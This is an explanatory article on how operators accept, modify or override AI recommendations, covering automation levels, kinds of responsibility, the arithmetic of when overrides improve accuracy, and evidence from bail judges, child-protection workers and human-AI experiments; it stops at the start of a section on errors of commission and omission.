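# Human authority over AI recommendations: accepting, modifying and rejecting them, and who is responsible for the result

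## What an operator can do with an AI recommendation

Many AI systems recommend an action and leave a person to decide whether to take it. In hospitals they propose diagnoses, in courts they estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and in industrial control rooms they propose machine settings. The person can usually reject the recommendation. Employers and regulators rely on this power to improve decisions and to settle who is responsible for the outcome.

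Here, a recommendation is an action, classification or value that an AI system proposes and a person may decline. The operator is the person who receives it and decides what to do with it, such as a doctor, judge or technician.

In an imaginary chemical plant, the temperature in a reactor starts to rise slowly, and an AI system connected to the plant's sensors recommends cutting the feed rate of raw material by 10%. The reaction gives off heat, so less feed means less heat, but also less product. The operator on shift can accept the recommendation, and the feed drops by 10%. She can modify it and cut the feed by 5% instead. Or she can reject it and either leave everything as it is or do something else, such as opening the cooling valve further. Rejecting a recommendation and acting differently is called an override.

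Any of these might be sensible. Suppose she knows that a mechanic will have a second coolant pump running within minutes, and the AI system has no data on the repair. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives almost this case as a reason for operators to take back a task: they may know that a piece of equipment is about to return from maintenance when the automation lacks that information. Relevant facts that the operator has and the AI system lacks are private information. A 5% cut may be exactly right if she is taking the pump into account, but without such information it may be only a compromise between trusting the system and distrusting it.

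### Approval, veto and the levels of automation

So far the AI system has only advised. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) borrows a definition of advising from psychology, in which the adviser has no authority over the person advised. That definition fits a system that only displays a line of text on a screen, but it fits less well if the system can also move a valve.

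Engineers can connect the recommendation to the valve in two main ways. In an approval design, the screen shows the 10% cut, and the valve moves only after the operator presses a button. In a veto design, the screen announces the cut and starts a countdown of, say, sixty seconds, after which the valve moves unless she has stopped it. She has the right to refuse in both designs, but if she is busy with an alarm on another unit and doesn't respond, the approval design leaves the reactor at full feed while the veto design cuts it. This is a good reason to prefer a veto design if the temperature really is rising, but not if a faulty sensor produced the reading.

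*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, sets out a ten-point scale of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. Recommendations fall in the middle of the scale. At level 4, the computer proposes one action, which the operator can ignore. At level 5, it carries out the action if she approves, and at level 6, it gives her a limited time to stop it. From level 7 upward, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to her afterwards.

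The nuclear industry has its own, coarser scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance, O'Hara and Fleger's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), has five levels: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. Choi and Kim's *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (2026) adapts the scale to software that takes reactor crews through their operating instructions step by step. The levels apply to the feed cut as follows.

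| Arrangement | Level in Sheridan and Verplank | Level in Choi and Kim | What the system does | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 4 | 3 | Displays the 10% cut | Whether to cut and by how much; she moves the valve herself |
| Approval design | 5 | 4 ("Consent") | Makes the cut once she agrees | Whether the cut happens |
| Veto design | 6 | 5 ("Exception") | Announces the cut, then makes it when the time runs out | Whether to stop it |
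| Autonomous operation | 7 to 10 | 6 | Makes the cut | At most, whether to intervene |

Choi and Kim place the tipping point between recommendation only and approval, where the operator changes from a controller who takes advice to an approver of actions that the machine performs. Their framework keeps a correction and override function fully available up to the veto level and partly available beyond it. This function matters because an approval screen with only an "Execute" button lets her accept or reject a recommendation but not modify it. If she wants to cut by only 5%, she has to reject the recommendation and make the smaller cut by hand.

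Sources use the term "exception" differently. In O'Hara and Higgins's account of the five levels, an operator under "operation by exception" must approve critical decisions and may intervene in the rest. Choi and Kim use "exception" for a system that acts unless someone vetoes it, although they treat their level as roughly equivalent to the regulator's. If a plant classes a feed cut as critical, the operator must approve it under the first definition, while under the second the system makes the cut unless someone vetoes it.

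Choi and Kim also suggest that the right level varies with the procedure. They favour a lower level in emergencies, to preserve the operator's authority and keep her involved in events. For routine running, they favour higher levels to lighten her load, because attention fades during long stretches of monitoring. But a veto is useful only if the operator is paying attention, and she is least likely to be doing so during long routine monitoring. They based the framework on a literature review, not trials with operators, so it is best read as a way of describing designs, not as evidence that one design works better than another.

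A single scale also leaves out everything that happens before the recommendation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split automation into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In the control room, sensors collect temperatures, software estimates where they are heading, the AI system selects the 10% cut, and the valve moves. The operator may have full control of the valve and still depend on the machine for the earlier stages. If the software discards an unusually hot reading as noise before it reaches her screen, she will choose freely but on wrong information.

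*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, reports the complaint that such scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders answer that the scales specify what "semi-autonomous" means for a given task, and that a level can change while the system is running. The committee distinguishes adaptive automation, in which the system sets the level, from adaptable automation, in which the operator does. Adaptable automation seems to do better on workload and task performance in the few studies that compare them, though an operator can become too busy to change the level. An operator who can veto a feed cut has less authority than the table suggests if the system can switch from requiring approval to allowing only a veto and the operator cannot stop it.

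### Formal authority and effective control

The levels describe formal authority, the right under the rules of the job to make the final decision. Effective control means having the information, time, skill and means to change the outcome for good reason. Even when the plant's manual gives an operator formal authority, effective control depends on the screen, the staffing, the training and the state of the reactor at that moment.

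A NATO working group listed five conditions for meaningful human control of an AI system, according to the National Academies committee. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. The operator at the chemical plant could lack any of these and still have formal authority. For example, she has little freedom of choice if her manager treats every refusal as misconduct, and she cannot affect the system if the valve does not respond to manual commands during an automatic sequence.

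The time an operator has to consider a recommendation depends on how many other things she has to watch. Choi and Kim note that the US regulator has approved three operators for up to twelve reactors in a single control room at plants designed by NuScale, a maker of small reactors. A sixty-second veto window that is long enough for one recommendation may be far too short for four at once.

The clearest cases of failed understanding come from aviation, although the automation there was flying the aircraft and not making recommendations. O'Hara and Higgins describe the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which 228 people died. Airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They then had full authority over the aircraft, but the accident investigators concluded that they probably never understood that they had lost three sources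 of airspeed information. In the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013, the pilots believed that the automatic throttle was controlling their speed. It was in a mode that did not control speed, and for a time neither the crew nor the automation was doing so. The pilots could have corrected the speed at any moment if they had known that they needed to.

### Four questions about one accident

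Suppose the operator cut the feed by 5%, the temperature kept climbing, and a relief valve released hot vapour that burned a technician. The question "Who was responsible?" then combines at least four separate questions.

Causal responsibility is the share of the outcome due to the operator. To estimate it, an investigator would ask what would have happened if she had let the 10% cut go through. Her change made a large difference if the vessel would otherwise have stayed within its limits, but little or none if it would have overheated anyway because the cooling had failed.

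Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. To judge it, the investigator needs to know what the operator believed and whether she had good grounds for it. If she chose 5% because the maintenance log wrongly showed the second pump as ready, she may have caused the injury without deserving blame for it. An operator who chose 5% because she could not be bothered to read the screen would deserve blame even if nobody had been hurt.

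Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a plant manager or a safety inspector. The operator has this duty even if she did nothing wrong, and her explanation may clear her. The engineers who set the length of the veto window may also have a duty to explain their decision, but investigators who examine only what happened in the control room will not ask them to.

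Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Depending on the law and on contracts, the employer, the developer of the AI system or the firm that serviced the pump may have to compensate the burned technician. The liable party need not be to blame, so an employer may have to pay for an accident in which no individual behaved badly.

If the operator had accepted the 10% cut and the vessel had overheated anyway, the developer's role would get more attention. She might say that she followed the system, but she would still have to explain why she agreed to the cut.

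### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Operators can over-rely on an AI by accepting wrong recommendations, or under-rely on it by rejecting right ones. The operator over-relied if she followed advice to cut that came from a broken sensor, and under-relied if she dismissed the advice when the temperature was truly rising. Researchers connect over-reliance with automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. They connect under-reliance with algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people.

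O'Hara and Higgins tie two older terms, misuse and disuse, to trust. Misuse comes from high trust in unreliable automation, and disuse comes from low trust in reliable automation. Calibrated trust lies between them and matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Judging reliability in a particular case is difficult. A system that gives good advice on 95 days out of 100 deserves a good deal of trust in general but none on the day its sensor fails, and the operator may have no way of telling that it has failed.

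Modified recommendations do not fit neatly under either heading. Suppose the AI recommended a 10% cut, the operator changed it to 5%, and the best cut would have been *x*%. The recommendation was off by |10 − *x*| percentage points and the operator's choice by |5 − *x*|, so her change was an improvement if *x* was below 7.5 and a mistake if it was above. This comparison treats cutting too much and cutting too little as equally bad. They are not equally bad near a temperature limit, where cutting too much loses some product but cutting too little can injure someone. An operator whose changes bring her closer to the best value on average could still make the plant more dangerous if most of her errors are cuts that are too small.

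### Why leave the decision with a person

People who defend the operator's authority argue that she can catch errors and that someone can answer for the result.

O'Hara and Higgins mostly argue for keeping people involved because they can catch errors. They argue that nuclear plants still need people to deal with events that designers did not foresee and to act as the last line of defence when automation fails. They add that human judgement should play a part in tasks with very serious consequences, but they don't say whether this is because people judge such matters better or because a person ought to take responsibility for the decision. They also report that automation weakens operators' ability to act as this last defence, because their manual skills decline, their attention drifts, and they lose track of what the system is doing. The case for keeping a person as a safeguard is therefore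 weakest where the automation has run longest without trouble.

The National Academies committee says people should be in charge because they are legally and morally responsible and accountable for their actions, and because they work more effectively when they are engaged. The first reason does not settle who is responsible when software selects a feed cut and the operator merely fails to stop it, because it is an open question how far that cut is her action. The committee is more guarded about performance, judging that people and AI systems together will not outperform either one alone unless the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions based on its output and exert control in time.

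The two reasons for giving an operator authority over AI recommendations, that she can catch errors and that she can answer for the result, need separate evidence. Testing whether operators catch errors requires comparing the results of the system alone, the person alone and the two together, and counting the good recommendations that people spoiled as well as the bad ones they stopped. Whether an operator can properly answer for the result depends on how much control she had, whom other people blame and what the law says. An operator who presses "Execute" four hundred times a month without reading the screen can be named in an incident report, but she catches no errors. An automatic cut-off that shuts the feed at a fixed temperature might catch more errors than she does, but it cannot answer to an inquiry.

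## Rejecting: when an override improves the result

Anyone who regularly overrides AI recommendations will correct some errors and reject some good advice. Whether overriding improves decisions overall depends on the share of wrong recommendations the operator catches, the share of right ones she rejects, and how often the AI is wrong.

### The condition for a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the AI system at the chemical plant can recommend only cutting the feed or leaving it alone, and engineers can work out afterwards which was correct. The AI is right with probability *p*. The operator overrides a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones. Because there are only two options, an override is correct exactly when the recommendation was wrong.

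A decision can turn out correct in two ways. Either the AI was right and the operator let the recommendation stand, which happens in a share *p*(1 − *f*) of all cases, or the AI was wrong and she overrode it, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)*h*. Adding these gives

accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

If she accepted everything, accuracy would be *p*. Her overrides add the errors she corrects, (1 − *p*)*h*, and take away the good recommendations she spoils, *pf*. They improve accuracy only if she corrects more than she spoils, which means that

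*h*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a recommendation is right. If the AI is right nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so for overrides to improve the result, the operator must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

If such a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong, an operator who overrides 60% of the wrong ones corrects 60 errors. If she also overrides 10% of the right ones, she adds 90 errors, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If she overrides only 3% of the right ones, she adds 27 errors, and accuracy rises from 90% to 93.3%. The difference comes entirely from how often she rejects good recommendations, since she corrects the same 60 errors in both cases.

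In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be correct. In the first case, 60 of her 150 overrides (40%) are correct, and in the second, 60 of 87 (69%) are.

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. The more careful operator is 20 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, so her overrides improve accuracy only until the AI is right slightly more than 95% of the time. Suppose a new version is right 97% of the time. If her skill is unchanged and the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the old ones, then in 1,000 cases she would correct 18 wrong recommendations and replace 29 right ones with wrong ones. Accuracy would fall from 97% to 95.9%.

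An operator who ignores the AI's recommendations replaces its accuracy with her own. If she is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the plant loses ten percentage points of accuracy. She can still do better than the AI alone, but only if she accepts most of its recommendations and overrides one when she has a particular reason to.

When there are more than two options, an operator can reject a wrong recommendation and still make a wrong decision. For example, the AI might wrongly recommend a 10% cut and she might wrongly make a 20% cut instead. In that setting, *h* should count only the wrong recommendations that she replaces with right decisions.

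### Pricing the errors

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Let *B* be the value of correcting an error and *C* the harm done by a needless override. Overriding does more good than harm if (1 − *p*)*hB* is larger than *pfC*. The operator who corrected 60 errors and spoiled 90 good recommendations lowered accuracy, but her overrides still did more good than harm if 60*B* was larger than 90*C*, that is, if *B* was more than 1.5 times *C*.

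At the reactor, whether overrides improve the result depends on whether the AI recommends cutting the feed or leaving it alone. Suppose that failing to make a necessary cut causes ten times as much loss, on average, as making an unnecessary one. When the AI recommends leaving the feed alone, a correct override prevents overheating and a needless one only loses some product, so *B* is ten times *C* and the operator's overrides are well worth having. When the AI recommends a cut, a correct override saves some product and a needless one leaves an overheating reactor at full feed. *B* is then a tenth of *C*, and an operator with the same *h* and *f* does a great deal of harm. The plant might reasonably let her order a cut on her own judgement but ask for a second opinion before she cancels one.

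Outside a factory, it is harder to agree on how much each kind of error matters. A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial must weigh the harm of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble against the harm of releasing someone who commits a crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, calls the choice of a risk threshold a normative question rather than an empirical one. Two judges may therefore disagree about whether to override the same recommendation even if they agree about how risky the defendant is.

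### Private information and noise

The figure of 90% is an average over all cases, and the AI may be much less accurate in cases where the operator has information that the AI lacks. Suppose that 40 of the plant's 1,000 recommendations come just before a mechanic restores a coolant pump, and that the AI, which has no data on repairs, is wrong in 30 of them. An operator who knows about the pump can expect only a quarter of those recommendations to be right. If she overrides all 40 and nothing else, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 10, which raises accuracy to 92%. She misses 70 of the AI's 100 errors, but she still meets the condition easily, because she is 27 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

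Private information can justify an override even if the AI makes better use of the information they share. But much of what an operator notices has little to do with the outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a risk-assessment algorithm as predicting from recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge has these facts too, along with others missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. The judge's prediction also contains noise from striking but uninformative cues, such as a defendant's demeanour, and from extraneous factors such as fatigue. A judge who detains someone because he seemed evasive may sincerely believe that she has useful information that the algorithm lacks. To find out whether she does, someone has to compare her decisions with what happened afterwards.

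### What an override rate leaves out

Overrides are much easier to count than to judge, because the system's log records every rejection but the outcome may take months to appear. A manager might therefore take a low override rate as a sign of healthy trust, or a high one as a sign of vigilance. The following three operators each override 150 of 1,000 recommendations from a system that is right 90% of the time.

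| Operator | Errors corrected | Good recommendations spoiled | Override rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides at random | 15 | 135 | 15% | 78.0% |
| Catches 60% of errors | 60 | 90 | 15% | 87.0% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 90 | 60 | 15% | 93.0% |

The override rate, (1 − *p*)*h* + *pf*, doesn't by itself show whether overrides improve the result, because that depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*. To measure *h* and *f* separately, an employer has to know which recommendations were right, either from later outcomes or from tests with planted errors.

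### Bail judges and their algorithm

The most detailed evidence on real overrides comes from the courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) covers 62 bail judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020.

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. The law in this city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant fails to appear in court or is arrested again. For each defendant, they received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct, and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detention for defendants with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. The report also contained facts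 the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Judges generally decided based on this report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes.

They could override recommendations for any reason. They rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

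These overrides are hard to score, so the shares *h* and *f* cannot simply be counted. A judge may reject a recommendation to release because she is stricter than the algorithm's designers, even if she agrees with how it ranks defendants by risk. And if she detains a defendant, nobody finds out what he would have done if released.

Angelova and colleagues accounted for strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. The researchers ask what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead. If it would have been 14%, the judge's discretion raised the rate by two percentage points. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would have the same misconduct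 rate as the algorithm.

This comparison still requires an estimate of misconduct for people whom the algorithm would have released and the judge detained. To make it, the researchers relied on the court's rota for assigning judges to shifts, which made it close to random which judge a defendant got, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data. The estimate was 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

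The judges did worse than the algorithm. At their existing release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges underperformed the algorithm, and 10% outperformed it. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. That last estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

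Angelova and colleagues also point out that the misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% they would expect if the court released everyone. This is strong evidence that the judges chose badly, but releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 132 of every 1,000 defendants were released and committed misconduct. If all 1,000 had been released, the figure would have been about 147.

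### What the better judges did differently

The researchers called a judge low-skill if the probability that she underperformed the algorithm was at least 90%, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore includes judges whose results were too uncertain to call, as well as the 10% who beat the algorithm. Misconduct among the defendants this group released was still 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm, on average, compared with 3.5 points higher for the low-skill judges. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases also predicted her performance in the second half, which would not happen if the good results had been luck.

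The two groups overrode about equally often, so a court could have learned almost nothing about which judges were best from their override rates. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree also didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The groups also treated the facts that the algorithm used in much the same way. The researchers trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from something other than the facts the algorithm used.

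Low-skill and high-skill judges responded differently to some of the information in defendants' reports. Low-skill judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release defendants whose reports mentioned aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges ranked demographic factors such as race higher than high-skill judges did, while high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

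Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. The algorithm did not have information about the violent case, but that information was not about the defendants the judges saw next.

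Better predictions may not explain all of the high-skill judges' advantage. These judges were more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment or supervision to a release, while low-skill judges relied more on monetary bail. If treatment prevents misconduct, a judge could achieve a lower misconduct rate than the algorithm without being any better at choosing whom to release. That would still be a good use of discretion, but the judge would be lowering the defendant's risk rather than correcting an error in the algorithm's estimate of it.

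### Could the judges have been pursuing something else?

Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges did worse than the algorithm because they had other aims. A judge who cared mainly about violent crime, for example, might tolerate missed court dates. The researchers repeated the analysis with only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and then weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. With the weighted measure, 91% of judges underperformed. The low-skill judges also don't seem to have been giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because judges who did better than the algorithm on accuracy tended to do better on fairness too. Fairness was measured as the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

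These checks make differing aims an unlikely explanation, although the data do not record judges' real motives. A recommendation may also change those motives. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found evidence consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions.

The algorithm was also fairly simple, adding up points for a defendant's record and circumstances. A more advanced machine-learning model would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, and 95% of judges would have done worse than it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six pretrial tools of this kind scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of predictive power, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Such tools make plenty of errors for a judge to correct, but most of the judges in this city could not tell which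 recommendations were wrong.

This evidence comes from only one city, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find limited evidence elsewhere on when judicial overrides help. Angelova and colleagues cite studies from other fields with mixed results. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires, and most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification in differences between patients. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. The hiring researchers could link override rates to results only because they had data on how the hires turned out.

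### Child protection and college advising

Child protection workers in the United States have had more success with an algorithm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect in one county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and they could visit only some of them. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The workers were free to investigate a family with a low score or pass over one with a high score.

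Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The workers achieved this by investigating more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, not by investigating more families or simply shifting their investigations to the children with the highest scores.

Grimon and Mills' explanation is that the algorithm predicted a child's level of risk, while the workers also considered how much difference an investigation would make. A child can be at high risk but gain little from another visit, so the team may be right to go against an accurate score. The bail judges had less scope to disagree on these grounds, because their legal task was to judge the same risks that their algorithm predicted.

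The workers also knew what the caller had just reported, while the algorithm drew on past welfare records. An analysis of the teams' notes suggests that, with the tool, they paid more attention to matters outside its data, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The tool may have saved them the effort of piecing together a long family history. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where the workers had expressed uncertainty.

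The trial is good evidence that workers with the tool did better than workers without it, but weaker evidence that they did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Neither the law nor practical conditions allowed the algorithm to decide any family's case, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how its decisions would have turned out. Their estimates favour the workers with the tool. Grimon and Mills note that this fits earlier research by De-Arteaga and others, in which experts partly corrected an algorithm's biases by using knowledge of the context and considering other objectives.

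The two studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell why the social workers did better than the judges. The social workers discussed each case as a group, while each judge decided alone. They also had a current allegation to consider alongside the score, and the algorithms predicted different things.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines how college advisers use information that an algorithm lacks. In a programme at Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of falling behind, and specially trained advisers decided how to respond. The university had randomly assigned 520 students to the programme and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher than those in ordinary advising, and after six years more of them had graduated.

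To find out what the advisers contributed, the researchers used logs of 5,269 meetings, in which advisers had recorded which of 20 interventions they used, such as correcting a student's schedule or recommending career counselling. The researchers compared students who looked alike in the records available to an algorithm but received different interventions. If an intervention is still linked to students' later grades or persistence, the adviser may have chosen it because of something missing from the records. Five interventions showed such a link, and they made up about two thirds of all those carried out. The advisers' written comments support this interpretation, since they mention money problems, personal circumstances and career goals.

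But an adviser could pass the test without any special knowledge. If career counselling helps everyone who gets it, students who received it will do better than similar students who did not, even if the adviser chose them at random. Schechtman and colleagues accept this and show that observational data alone cannot prove that an adviser targeted an intervention expertly. They also had no access to the risk scores the advisers had seen, so they could not tell when an adviser overrode one. The study makes it plausible that advisers use private information well, but it does not measure the quality of their overrides.

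### Results across many experiments

Laboratory experiments avoid many of these problems, because the researcher knows the correct answer in every case and can test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone in each experiment. The first result matters most to a hospital where a doctor must make the final decision, and the second to a hospital that could automate it.

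The average also covers two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but where the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these losses generally arose while people had full authority to accept or reject it.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the divide with an experiment that used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%.

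The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so in each one overrides improved the overall result only if participants were at least 2.7 times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. They far exceeded that ratio in the bird task, where raising accuracy from 73% to 90% meant correcting at least 170 of the AI's 270 errors in every 1,000 cases. In the hotel task, they introduced 40 more errors per 1,000 cases than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. The results of both tasks fit that explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

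These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, with an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The margins of error of the older and newer results overlap, so the results do not show that the shortfall has grown.

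The newer estimate of the shortfall is based on only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern has appeared in two largely separate bodies of research.

### Whether operators can learn when to override

People might override better if they learned which of their overrides were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the correct answer after each case in only 10 of them. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice or feedback, which gave participants little chance to discover where the AI was weak.

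In experiments that gave participants feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, and in experiments without feedback they did slightly worse. Berger and colleagues describe this difference as tentative. It was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with good results when participants received feedback and with bad results when they did not. But none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so those that gave it may also have differed in other ways.

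Bail judges get poor feedback of this kind. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, she never learns whether she was right. If she releases someone who is arrested again, a different judge usually hears the new case. She could spend years overriding the algorithm without finding out that her overrides were no better than chance.

Repeated use can also make an operator worse. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes three ways people may change as they get used to a system. They may come to accept its output too readily (automation bias), which lowers *h* in the override condition. They may grow tired of its alerts and ignore them (alert fatigue), which raises *f*. Or they may gradually learn when to rely on it, which raises *h* or lowers *f*.

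The careful operator at the chemical plant at first caught 60% of wrong recommendations and rejected 3% of right ones, which gave the plant 33 more correct decisions per 1,000. If, after a year of mostly good advice, she catches 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the right ones, she corrects 20 errors and rejects 18 good recommendations per 1,000, so her overrides add only two correct decisions. A trial run only in her first week would not have shown this decline. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

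## Accepting: justified reliance and routine approval

Most operators accept most recommendations. The careful operator at the chemical plant accepts 913 in every 1,000 and overrides the other 87. When she accepts the advice to cut the feed by 10%, she may have checked the temperature trend and the cooling flow and reached the same conclusion. She may have accepted it without checking because the system has given good advice in hundreds of similar situations. Or she may have pressed the button out of habit, without reading it.

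The plant's log has the same entry in each case: a time, a recommendation and the word "accepted". An investigator can't tell from this whether a person really made the decision. The delay before the click helps a little, since half a second is too short for a careful check. But a delay of two minutes doesn't prove that the operator checked the recommendation, because she may have been on the phone.

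Researchers therefore use other methods to see whether people check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* recorded where people looked as they read 24 chest X-rays with AI advice, which was wrong for six of them. An employer can also plant wrong recommendations and count how many the operators accept. This test identifies people who check, but it doesn't separate reasonable reliance from inattention, because both lead an operator to accept the planted error.

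### When a good record is reason enough

Relying on a system without checking can be sensible, because checks take time. Suppose that a recommendation is right with probability *p*, that a check catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, that each accepted error costs *L*, and that a check costs *k*. Leaving aside any good advice that a check leads the operator to reject, checking is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*dL* > *k*

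If an accepted error loses the plant ten hours, a five-minute check that catches 60% of errors saves an average of 36 minutes when the system is right 90% of the time. When the system is right 99% of the time, the check saves an average of 3.6 minutes, which is less than it takes. The operator then has good reason to accept without checking, unless an error could injure someone, which would make the loss far larger.

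Doctors seem to have been mostly justified in accepting AI advice on ear disease. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. They disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 395 of those, or 79%. When they switched, they were correct 96% of the time. When they rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was correct only 32% of the time. They would have done better to accept the AI's answer more often, so a high acceptance rate alone is not enough evidence of blind acceptance.

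An AI system's good record is a weaker reason to accept its recommendation when the case is unlike most of those in the record. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that following the system would have led to better results than the doctors' actual treatments. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, where the estimates slightly favoured the doctors' treatments. Doctors most want advice in these cases, but the system's overall record is a poor guide to how well it handles them.

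### Errors of commission and omission

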